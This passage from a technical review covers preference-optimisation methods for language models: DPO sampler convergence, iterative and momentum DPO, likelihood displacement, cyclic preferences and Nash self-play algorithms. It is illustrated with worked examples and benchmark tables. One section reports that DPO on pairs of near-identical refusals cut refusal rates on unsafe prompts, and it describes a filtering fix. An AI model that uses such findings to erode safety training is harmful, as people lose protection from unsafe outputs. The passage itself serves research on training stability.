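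The part of the update proportional to δ now cancels the old error exactly, leaving only terms in δ². The largest error after a step is at most half the square of the largest error before it, which gives a bound of 0.5^(2^T − 1) after T steps. This convergence is quadratic, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step.

This reward-guided sampler requires the true rewards, so nobody can run it. The policy-guided sampler uses the policy's own scores instead, and its bound is only slightly weaker, at 0.611^(2^T − 1). The table shows the error for A and C in the running example, calculated from the update rules, and the general bounds after four steps.

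| Steps | Uniform | Reward-guided | Policy-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0034 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.000002 | 0.00000007 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | about 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Bound after 4 | 0.12 | 0.00003 | 0.0006 |

The policy-guided sampler is initially identical to the uniform one because all margins are 0. It then does better than the reward-guided sampler here, despite having a weaker bound.

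Shi and colleagues prove that uniform sampling cannot match this by using a better step size, using the same three rewards, 1, 1/3 and 0. The logistic function has slopes of 0.197, 0.224 and 0.243 at the three gaps, so no single step size removes the proportional part of all three errors. For every step size up to twice the one above, and any start close enough to the optimum, the largest error shrinks by at most a constant factor per step. In the running example, each step eventually multiplies the error by about one sixth, which is still fast enough for most purposes.

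### Noise and language models

In practice, a learner estimates the gradient from a limited number of judgments. Suppose each update to a score contains random noise of size s, with s below 1/576. Shi and colleagues prove that both mixed samplers reduce the root-mean-square error of every pair to at most 14s after about log(1/s) steps. The policy-guided sampler must also reject some pairs whose margins exceed 1. With s = 0.001, the error is at most 0.014 after six steps.

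The analysis includes no corresponding result for uniform sampling, so it doesn't establish that the mixed samplers keep their advantage under noise. In the running example, uniform sampling with exact gradients gets below 0.014 in two steps, and noise could easily hide the difference in speed.

A language model also cannot sample uniformly, since almost all token sequences are gibberish. Shi and colleagues show that a policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most the average error over pairs with one output from the optimal policy and one from the current policy. Errors on unlikely outputs therefore matter little. For some pairs, their practical sampler draws both responses from the current policy. For the rest, it draws one response from a policy that amplifies the current policy's changes from the reference policy by half, and the other from a policy that undoes half of those changes.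 Mixing the current and reference models' log-probabilities token by token approximates both of these policies.

They trained models for three rounds on two sets of prompts. A reward model labelled the pairs and also judged the results. The final win rates against the reference model on test prompts, in percent, were:

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3 | 79.0 |
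| Both from the current policy | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| One from each | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7 | 84.4 |

Most of the improvement over the first row comes from drawing responses from the current policy, which adds 5.0 and 4.5 points. The theory doesn't explain this gain, because it treats the first two rows as versions of the same uniform sampler. The mixed sampler adds another 2.4 and 0.9 points, but the 0.9-point gain is about as large as the standard deviation across the three runs. The judge was the same model that supplied the labels, so an independent judge might rank the methods differently.

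The convergence rates apply to tabular policies, where each output has its own parameter that can change without affecting the others. They also require rewards to stay between 0 and 1, because if judges unanimously preferred one output to another, the target margin between the two would be infinite.

### Repeated rounds

DPO often runs in several rounds, with new responses in each. One version keeps the original reference policy throughout. In another, iterative DPO, the policy from each round becomes the reference for the next, and this changes where training ends up. With perfect data, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, so after t rounds the policy is

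π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(t · r(y)/β)

After t rounds of iterative DPO, the policy is the optimal one for a penalty of β/t. In the running example with β = 0.5, the probability of A is 0.715 after one round, 0.919 after two and 0.980 after three. Iterative DPO therefore approaches a policy that always gives the best output, rather than the KL-penalised optimum for the original reference.

He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove that its shortfall in expected reward shrinks as 1/T over T rounds, if data are unlimited. They then add momentum, a standard way to speed up optimisation by continuing in the direction of the last change. If π̂_t is the policy trained in round t, the reference for the following round is

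π_t(y) ∝ π̂_t(y) · (π̂_t(y) / π̂_{t−1}(y))^α

with α between 0 and 1. This step needs no extra data. With α = 0.3 and perfect data, three accelerated rounds are worth 3.69 ordinary ones, and the probability of A reaches 0.992.

With momentum α, the shortfall shrinks as (1 − α)/T. If the best output also beats every other by a fixed amount of reward, the distance to the best policy falls exponentially, and momentum multiplies the exponent by 1/(1 − α). Both results assume that the policy class contains every policy the updates require and that log-probability ratios are bounded.

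Momentum improves the convergence rate for smooth convex functions from 1/T to 1/T², but here it gains only a constant factor. A larger α also amplifies the error from limited data. Apart from the coverage terms, He and colleagues' bound depends on β and 1 − α only through their product, so the theory gives no reason to prefer momentum to a smaller β.

The experiments tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct with about 20,000 prompts per round. PairRM selected the best and worst of several responses to each prompt. The table gives length-adjusted win rates, in percent, against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. Before this training, the model scored 17.1.

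| Round | Iterative DPO | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| 2 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| 3 | 30.0 | 31.7 |

Two rounds with momentum did about as well as three without. But the result was sensitive to α: after the first round, extrapolating with six values from 0.1 to 0.6 gave win rates between 24.4% and 28.2%, with no clear trend. The value He and colleagues chose, 0.3, was the best of the six. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, the average score over all eight categories fell slightly during training with either method, partly because the training data contained little mathematics or code.

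### The quality of the samples

New rounds also change which outputs are compared. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows that, when each output's score can change independently, a gradient step raises an output's score if it wins more often against the outputs it is paired with than the current scores predict, and lowers the score if it wins less often.

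In the running example, whether B's score rises or falls depends on the sampler. The initial policy predicts that every output wins half the time, so B's score rises if it is compared only with C, because it wins 58% of those comparisons. Its score falls if it is compared with A and C equally often, because it then wins only 46%.

The paper then studies iterative DPO in a model where the prompt is a list of numbers and the output is a single number. The reward is minus the squared distance from a target, and the policy is a normal distribution. If each round reaches its exact optimum, the distance between the policy's mean and the target after t rounds is the starting distance multiplied by

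β / (β + 2tv)

where v is the policy's initial variance. With β = 0.5 and v = 1, a fifth of the distance is left after one round and about 2% after ten.

One way to improve the data is to draw K outputs and pair the best one with an ordinary draw. When the policy is far from the target, this increases the curvature of the loss and the upper bound on its gradient, which should speed up learning. Near the target, the curvature is at most three quarters of its value under ordinary sampling, so the method is most useful early in training.

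The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback. When they replaced the preferred responses with the best of the model's own samples, the resulting policy won 52.7% of comparisons with one trained by ordinary DPO. A second round, using new samples from that policy, raised the win rate to 58.6%. The second policy also had more training, so better data may not account for the whole gain.

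### Why greedy methods work

A learner that draws only from its current policy might never discover that a neglected output is better. Bandit algorithms usually try uncertain options deliberately to avoid this, but greedy online alignment does not. In each round, it fits a reward to all the judgments so far, computes the KL-penalised optimal policy for that reward, and draws the next outputs from that policy.

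*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* shows why this can be enough. If rewards lie between −B and B, the KL penalty keeps the probability of every output within a factor of exp(2B/β) of its reference probability. With B = 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is about 55. Every output that the reference policy can produce can therefore still appear in the comparisons.

The paper guarantees bounded total regret only for the output that the learned reward ranks first. An earlier bound for the same method is on how far the whole policy is from the KL-penalised optimum, and it grows as log T. In the running example, the first kind of regret is zero as soon as the learned reward ranks A first, but the second stays positive until the policy produces A exactly 71.5% of the time. While the learner collects feedback, the outputs that users see are still random, and the bounded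 regret doesn't include their quality.

The proof requires the best output to lead every other by a fixed minimum amount under every reward the learner might fit. This excludes ties for first place, such as two equally good answers to a question. With pairwise feedback, the guarantee also applies only after a number of rounds proportional to exp(8B/β), a factor of about 9 million for B = 1 and β = 0.5.

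The same paper proves that when an offline learner is trained on comparisons of outputs from the reference policy, its regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. That bound doesn't contain the factor of 9 million. The analysis therefore helps explain why greedy methods don't get stuck, but not why online training often beats offline training.

In a simulation with six possible outputs, regret per round fell to almost zero within 100 rounds. The best output always led by at least 0.27. But the learner could also fit a reward that tied all six outputs, so the simulation didn't meet the theorem's conditions, as the paper acknowledges.

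### Whether trained policies rank pairs correctly

Convergence theory describes the policy that training should reach, while *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* examines the ranking accuracy of policies trained in practice. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred output a higher probability than the other. Ranking a pair correctly is different from having a positive margin on it, because the margin is measured relative to the reference policy.

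Most of the tuned models in the study ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. The researchers also calculated the accuracy that perfect training would achieve. If a share p of judges prefer the winner, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing the winner rather than the loser by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). With p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, this factor is about a million, enough to correct most mistakes in the reference policy. For four 7-billion-parameter models on the AlpacaFarm dataset, the results in percent were:

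| Model | Actual | Ideal (median) | Actual, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr DPO | 42 | 99 | 54 | 98 |
| Tulu 2 DPO | 42 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| Gemma IT | 40 | 93 | 54 | 73 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 40 | 99 | 53 | 97 |

The medians are over a range of β values. Accuracy without the adjustment can fall below 50% because preferred responses tend to be longer, and longer text has a lower probability.

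The reference policy explains much of the gap. Suppose it is exp(c) times as likely to produce the loser as the winner. DPO then has to raise the margin from 0 to βc, lowering the loss on that pair to −log σ(βc), before the ranking is correct. If the loser is 20 times as likely and β = 0.1, the loss only has to fall from 0.693 to 0.554. But differences accumulate over long responses. If both responses have 200 tokens and each token of the loser is on average 28% more likely than the corresponding token of the winner, c is about 50 and the loss must fall to 0.007.

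When three models trained with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues reached their lowest loss on held-out pairs, they had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because margins grew on pairs already in the right order. Margins also grew on many of the wrongly ranked pairs, but not enough to reverse them.

Low ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the policy writes badly. Early in training, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the policy's own responses rose together. Later, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still going down. The researchers don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and they suggest that large margins may damage the policy's ability to write.

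### When preferred outputs become less likely

The loss can also fall while the preferred output becomes less probable, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. This can happen because DPO constrains only the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities. Suppose β = 1 and the winner and loser both start with probability 0.30. If the winner falls to 0.20 and the loser to 0.02, the margin rises from 0 to 2.30 and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.095. The remaining 0.38 of probability has moved to outputs outside the pair.

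Sometimes training should lower the preferred output's probability. In the running example, B is preferred to C, but the optimal policy lowers B's probability from 0.333 to 0.188 because A is better than both. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign when the outputs that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

Training a tabular policy on a single pair always makes the winner more likely. In a neural network, outputs share parameters, so raising one can raise or lower others. A language model computes a vector from the text so far and scores each possible next token by the dot product of this vector and the token's vector. Training on a pair of single-token answers moves the text's vector in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's.

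Suppose that the vectors have one component, which measures agreement and is 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's component by a multiple of −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5, towards agreement. Four shifts of 0.5 change the probabilities as follows:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| No | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Never | 0.30 | 0.02 |

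"No" was twice as likely as "Never" before training and is now 5.4 times as likely, which meets the goal of the training, but the model now usually outputs "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found this in real models. They trained three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the answers that gained most were harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

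Earlier researchers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples or tokens, and the initial training on example answers. *LeanPO* (2025) lists the same three causes for models that answer questions about videos, and argues that repetitive footage makes displacement worse. Razin and colleagues' experiments show that displacement doesn't require several examples, several tokens, or the initial training.

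### Similar pairs and lost refusals

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They sum the network's hidden vectors over all the tokens in each response, take the dot product of the winner's and loser's sums, and subtract the squared length of the winner's sum. A high score means that the network represents the two responses similarly.

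They sorted preference pairs by this score and trained on groups of 512 at a time. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Earlier work had proposed the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other as a predictor of displacement, but it didn't predict displacement here.

The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from models that already refused most such prompts, and always labelled a refusal as better than an answer. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so they used a reward model to choose the preferred response. DPO nevertheless lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

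Two refusals of the same request are close to a tie, and choosing the winner at random gave similar results, so the experiment illustrates another danger of inventing winners for tied pairs. A half-label would have had no effect on these pairs at the start of training.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Adding a loss term that rewards a high probability for the preferred response also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. The filter has to discard at least about 85% of the pairs, since refusals fell again when more were kept. Pairs with one refusal and one answer tended to have low scores, so discarding pairs whose responses are both refusals or both answers might give much of the benefit without computing a score.

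### Later measurements and remedies

Similarity between responses to different prompts can also cause displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one gradient step on a single pair made the winner more likely, the loser less likely, and a response similar to the winner more likely. After one step on the whole dataset, however, many winners had become less likely. The paper attributes this to updates for one response spilling over to others with related meanings.

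Other researchers have changed the training problem itself. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a bilevel method, which nests one optimisation problem inside another. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace part of the trouble to DPO's derivation. They prove that the same loss can be derived from a problem whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset.

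A response's contribution to the KL penalty is proportional to t log t, where t is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. This is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than at 1. In the full KL divergence, the probabilities must add up to 1, so the total is still lowest when the policy equals the reference. But when the penalty leaves out most responses, it can be reduced by lowering the probability of those that remain. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as every response in it, the solution gives each response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability.

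This proves that displacement is compatible with DPO's objective, but not that gradient descent will find a solution with displacement. It also doesn't explain which responses gain probability, whereas Razin and colleagues' analysis does for single tokens.

Pipano and colleagues' remedy, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1. This changes the score of a response from β · log t to β · log(t)/t. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on summaries of Reddit posts and report that it showed less displacement than with DPO and performed competitively.

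Displacement can still happen with SquaredPO. With β = 1, if the winner's probability falls to half its reference value and the loser's to a tenth, the margin is 21.6, so the loss is almost zero even though both responses have become less likely. But SquaredPO puts less pressure on the policy to go that far. When the loser has fallen to a quarter of its reference probability and the winner hasn't changed, the pair's weight is 0.2 in DPO and 0.004 in SquaredPO.

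## Preferences that form cycles

The convergence results above assume that each output has a true reward, but no set of rewards can represent some preferences. Suppose judges prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. To match these majorities, A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

### Mistaking a cycle for a tie

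Suppose the judges compare each pair equally often and a learner fits the Bradley-Terry model. If all three scores are equal, the model predicts that every output wins half the time. A actually beats B 70% of the time and C 30% of the time, so the gradients from these two comparisons cancel for A's score. The same happens for B and C. Because the loss is convex in the scores, equal scores are the best fit. They give a loss of 0.693, the same as guessing, while a model that could represent the cycle would reach 0.611.

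DPO treats the cycle as a three-way tie and leaves the policy at the reference. Every policy would be equally good if the three outputs really tied, but in a cycle another policy may beat the reference. For example, if the reference produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, a policy that always produces C wins 64% of comparisons with it.

The fit also depends on which pairs the sampler selects. If judges never compare A with C, the model fits a margin of 0.85 for A over B and 0.85 for B over C. It then predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

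A general preference model can represent cycles because it scores pairs of outputs instead of single outputs. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one whose score changes sign when the two outputs are swapped. Scores of 0.85 each for A against B, B against C and C against A reproduce the cycle exactly.

### Where cycles come from

Pooling judges' votes in a dataset can produce a cycle even if each judge is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Condorcet's paradox in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. One third of judges rank A ≻ B ≻ C, another third B ≻ C ≻ A, and the rest C ≻ A ≻ B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair ties, a reward can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities form no cycle.

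Some judges must have inconsistent preferences themselves, because pooling the preferences of consistent judges cannot produce the 70% cycle. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the cycle's three preferences, so the three percentages add up to at most 200 in any group of consistent judges. Here they add up to 210.

One cause of cycles is judging options by several criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot judged on position, speed and stability, where the option that does better on two of the three wins. Suppose the order from best to worst is A, B, C on position; C, A, B on speed; and B, C, A on stability. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

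### The preference game

Without rewards to maximise, a learner needs another goal. In the preference game, two policies each produce an output for the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its output. A Nash policy wins at least half the time against every other policy.

In the 70% cycle, the Nash policy produces A, B and C equally often. Any single output wins (50 + 70 + 30)/3 = 50% of comparisons with this mixture, so no opponent can win more than half. Every other mixture loses to at least one output more than half the time.

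The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. Without a KL penalty, it is the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against the policy, minus the policy's win rate against that opponent. A policy that always produces A has a gap of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the equal mixture has a gap of zero.

If some preferences in the cycle are stronger than others, the Nash policy produces the outputs in unequal shares. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The Nash policy then produces C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. A Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first because A has the best average record against the other two outputs, but a policy that always produces A loses to C 60% of the time.

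Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash policy always gives the same response if a majority prefers it to each of the others. This holds even if the majority is 51% and the other responses form a cycle. If no response beats all the others, the Nash policy mixes at least three responses, which they see as a way to preserve minority preferences.

Practical methods usually add a KL penalty for each player, which pulls the Nash policy towards the reference policy. In the 70% cycle, with a penalty weight of τ = 0.1 and the reference that favours A, the resulting policy produces A 58% of the time, B 8% and C 34%. C still beats this policy 60% of the time.

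### Self-play and the average policy

A policy can search for the equilibrium by playing against itself. The simplest approach switches to the best reply to the current policy in each round, but in the cycle it moves from A to C to B and back to A forever.

Online mirror descent takes smaller steps. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, define the loss of a policy π in round t by its results against the current policy π_t:

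ℓ_t(π) = −P(π ≻ π_t) + τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The learner replaces this loss with its tangent at π_t and adds η · KL(π ‖ π_t), which keeps the next policy close to the current one. Up to a constant, the slope for output y is −P(y ≻ π_t) + τ · log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)). Setting the derivative of the whole expression equal across outputs gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/η) · π_ref(y)^(τ/η) · π_t(y)^(1 − τ/η)

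The first factor favours outputs that do well against the current policy, and the other two pull towards the reference and current policies. The learning rate is 1/η.

For example, suppose τ = 0, η = 1 and a policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Their win rates against the policy are 0.50, 0.36 and 0.64. One update changes the probabilities to 0.798, 0.087 and 0.115.

Low online regret now implies that the average policy is close to equilibrium. Without a KL penalty, the current policy always wins half the time against itself, so the regret compared with any fixed policy π is the sum of P(π ≻ π_t) − ½. Dividing by T gives

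P(π ≻ average policy) − ½ ≤ R_T/T

where the average policy picks one of the T rounds at random and answers with that round's policy. No opponent can therefore beat it by more than the average regret. For three outputs and a well-chosen learning rate, the standard bound on R_T is √(T · log 3 / 2), or 74 after 10,000 rounds. Every opponent then wins at most 50.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to the game with a KL penalty, where the duality gap also shrinks as 1/√T.

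### Iterative Nash policy optimisation

Mirror descent needs each output's win rate against the current policy, which takes a lot of work to estimate. Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), introduced by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this estimate by turning the update into a pairwise loss in three steps.

First, they compare two outputs so that the normalising constant cancels. Define

h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − (τ/η) · log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) − (1 − τ/η) · log(π_t(y)/π_t(y′))

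The mirror descent update is the only policy for which h(y, y′) equals (P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t))/η on every pair. Minimising the squared difference between these two quantities therefore recovers the update.

Second, they replace the win rates with a single vote. If y and y′ are independent draws from π_t, then y′ is a random opponent for y, and the average vote for y equals its win rate. The same holds for y′. Setting the target to 1/η if y wins and 0 if it loses therefore changes the expected squared loss only by a constant.

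Third, they use each vote in both orders, as IPO does, which gives the loss

(h(w, l) − 1/(2η))²

for winner w and loser l. At the equal mixture in the 70% cycle, the three comparisons pull in a circle and cancel, so the policy stays at equilibrium.

Related methods handle the win rates differently. According to Zhang and colleagues, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) estimates the win rates from samples, while direct Nash optimisation (DNO) estimates them in theory but uses DPO's loss in practice. Nash-MD applies mirror descent around a mixture of the current and reference policies, but a language model can only sample from this mixture approximately.

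The experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds. Labels came either from a Bradley-Terry reward model or from a preference model that compares two responses directly. The table gives win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions:

| Method | Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | none | 16.0 | 10.2 |
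| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| SPPO | preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| INPO | reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| INPO | preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 |

INPO beat iterative DPO by about 10 points even when the labels came from the reward model, whose preferences cannot form cycles. Most of its advantage must therefore come from something other than handling cycles, such as the squared loss or the pull towards both earlier policies. The preference model added 5.0 and 3.1 points, but this may be because it judges more accurately, not because it can represent cycles.

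The experiments also depart from the theory. For each prompt, the current policy generated eight responses, and a knockout tournament of 11 comparisons selected the best and worst for training, whereas the proof requires two random draws. If preferences among the responses form a cycle, the tournament's winner also depends on which responses are compared first.

### Keeping only the last policy

The guarantee for the average policy doesn't cover the policy from the last round. If three rounds produce policies that always give A, C and B, respectively, their average is the exact Nash policy of the 70% cycle, but each policy alone loses to some output 70% of the time. Deploying the average would mean storing every round's model and picking one at random for each prompt, because averaging the parameters of neural networks generally gives a different policy.

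Plain mirror descent moves away from equilibrium in this example. The three outputs' win rates against any policy average ½, so each update raises their average log-probability by 1/(2η) before normalisation. Normalising then subtracts log Z, which is at least 1/(2η) because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never below the average of the exponents. The average log-probability therefore falls whenever the win rates differ, and the policy spirals towards the edge, where some output has almost no probability.

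A KL penalty stops the spiral. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a learning rate that shrinks over time, the last policy's divergence from the penalised Nash policy is at most

32C² / (τ²(T + 1))

where C is at least 1. Their experiments used τ = 0.0017 and three rounds, for which this bound is at least 2.9 million. It gives no information about the models they trained, and the target is still the compromise with the reference policy.

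In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the penalty and analyse optimistic multiplicative weights. This method modifies mirror descent by counting the latest win rates twice, as a forecast of the next round. Near equilibrium in the 70% cycle, with a learning rate of 2, plain mirror descent increases the distance to the equal mixture by about 2.6% a round, while the optimistic version reduces it by about 2.9%.

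They prove that the last policy converges linearly after an initial period. Reaching a duality gap of δ then takes a number of rounds proportional to log(1/δ), compared with 1/δ or 1/δ² for the earlier methods they list. For δ = 0.01, these are about 5, 100 and 10,000 rounds respectively, ignoring constants and the initial period.

The result requires an equilibrium that gives every output some probability. Language models can produce gibberish that loses to every sensible answer, and no equilibrium gives such outputs any probability. The bound on the initial period grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the algorithm approaches. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, depending on the game, the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly even with two actions per player.

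### Turning the average into the last policy

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, found a general way to convert convergence of the average policy into convergence of the last policy. Each player runs an ordinary algorithm in the background but plays the running average of that algorithm's policies, so the last policy played is the average.

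The background algorithm still needs the win rates against the opponent's hidden policy, which the player can calculate because payoffs are linear. For example, if an output wins 60% of the time against the first policy and 55% against the average of the first two, its win rate against the second must be 2 × 55 − 60 = 50%.

Applying this to optimistic multiplicative weights makes the duality gap of every policy played shrink as log d/T, where d is the number of actions. The method doesn't require a unique equilibrium or one that gives every output positive probability. But Cai and colleagues note that it needs linear payoffs, which a KL penalty rules out, and that it still requires computing the running average. Computing that average for neural networks was the original difficulty.

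These rates also assume that players see the payoff of every action. Convergence is slower if they see only the payoff of the action they chose. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026), the best expected rate is then 1/t^(1/2) for the average policy but 1/t^(1/3) for the last policy. After 10,000 rounds, these rates equal 0.01 and about 0.046. The paper gives an algorithm that closes this gap if each player also sees the opponent's action. Self-play meets this condition because the learner generates both outputs.

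### Finding strong opponents

If a policy never produces an output, that output cannot reveal the policy's weaknesses. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, construct a game in which INPO is very unlikely to make progress until it has seen on the order of exp(1/(4β)) samples, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. For β = 0.01, this is about 70 billion samples.

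Their algorithm, exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), adds a term that rewards a high probability for the policy's own recent outputs, which keeps updates small. It also adds an explorer policy, which searches for opponents about which the existing comparisons provide little information. The guarantee no longer contains the exponential factor, but the number of judgments needed in round t grows as t³, so round 100 alone needs about a million.

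A simpler version, DENPO, replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds and compared it with INPO at four step sizes. The table shows mean win rates over three runs:

| Method | Step size | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | default | 45.8 | 50.8 |
| DENPO | default | 44.3 | 50.7 |
| INPO | 8 times larger | 26.8 | 17.7 |
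| DENPO | 8 times larger | 47.9 | 55.1 |

At the default step size, DENPO was no better than INPO. Its advantage came from being able to use larger steps, and the table doesn't show whether exploration or the stabilising term made this possible. The labels came from a reward model, so the experiment did not test cyclic preferences.

### More than one opponent

Training against a single opponent can make the policy oscillate. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore train it against several opponents at once, usually its own earlier versions. In the loss, a weighted sum of the earlier policies' log-probability ratios replaces the single reference. If all players share one judge, the average policy approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. They also try giving each player a different reward model, but this version has no such guarantee.

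Wu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The version with earlier policies scored 57.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 56.1% for INPO, and 52.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 48.0%. The AlpacaEval difference is small enough to be chance, since the benchmark has 805 questions. They also point to a score of 3.33% on the AIME mathematics competition, where INPO scored zero, but that is one correct answer out of 30.

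### Cycles between trajectories

For robots, Colaço Carr and colleagues define preferences between state-action pairs and compare policies by how often they visit each pair in the long run. Under a condition that stops the robot from getting trapped in separate parts of the environment, they prove that at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state. That policy may have to be random, as in the preference game.

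Their algorithm, hedged policy iteration, updates the policy in each state by mirror descent. The last policy may not converge, so the theory uses the average of the state-action frequencies over all rounds, whose gap shrinks as 1/√K after K rounds. To get this average into one network in practice, they propose storing samples from every round and training a final policy to imitate them.

The researchers tested a neural-network version on 13 simulated control tasks. On 12 of them, its confidence interval for learning efficiency was above or overlapped that of an earlier self-play method. Overlapping intervals don't show an advantage, so this result doesn't fully support their conclusion that the method is significantly more efficient. Only two of the tasks had cyclic preferences. In one, a simulated walker had to satisfy each of three criteria equally often, much like the equal mixture of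 A, B and C.

### The case for scalar rewards

A scalar reward is simpler than a preference game. Scoring eight responses takes eight evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 28, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use a scalar reward. A preference game is worth the extra complexity only if cycles are common and strong enough to matter.

There is little evidence on how often preferences form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured how often language models formed cycles when judging long answers to questions, and found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These figures don't show how often people's preferences form cycles, and some of the cycles may be noise. A judge who chose at random between each pair of three answers would form a cycle a quarter of the time.

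Counting violations can also exaggerate their importance. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that if a judge prefers A to B and B to C, a simple count gives a 49% preference for A over C the same weight as a 0% preference. The paper proposes measuring the size of the deviation instead.

Liu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that cycles are common. In a simulation, about 6% of the possible ways to divide judges among the six rankings of three responses produced a cycle. They also prove that, for a fixed panel of at least three judges, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. For this proof, they assume that each judge's ranking is drawn at random from a Plackett-Luce model with a fixed weight for each response.

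Under that model, however, the probability that a random judge ranks one response above another follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. If the weights all differ, a large enough panel would almost always agree with their order. The cycles in the theorem therefore come from having few judges relative to the number of similar responses, and they don't show that the wider population's preferences are cyclic.

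If cycles come from pooling different judges' preferences, separating the judges may work better than solving a game. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in a language model's choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings and recovers those orderings from the pooled choices. In Condorcet's example, the Nash policy gives each group its favourite output a third of the time. Using a separate reward for each group would give everyone their favourite every time, if the system knows which group each user belongs to.

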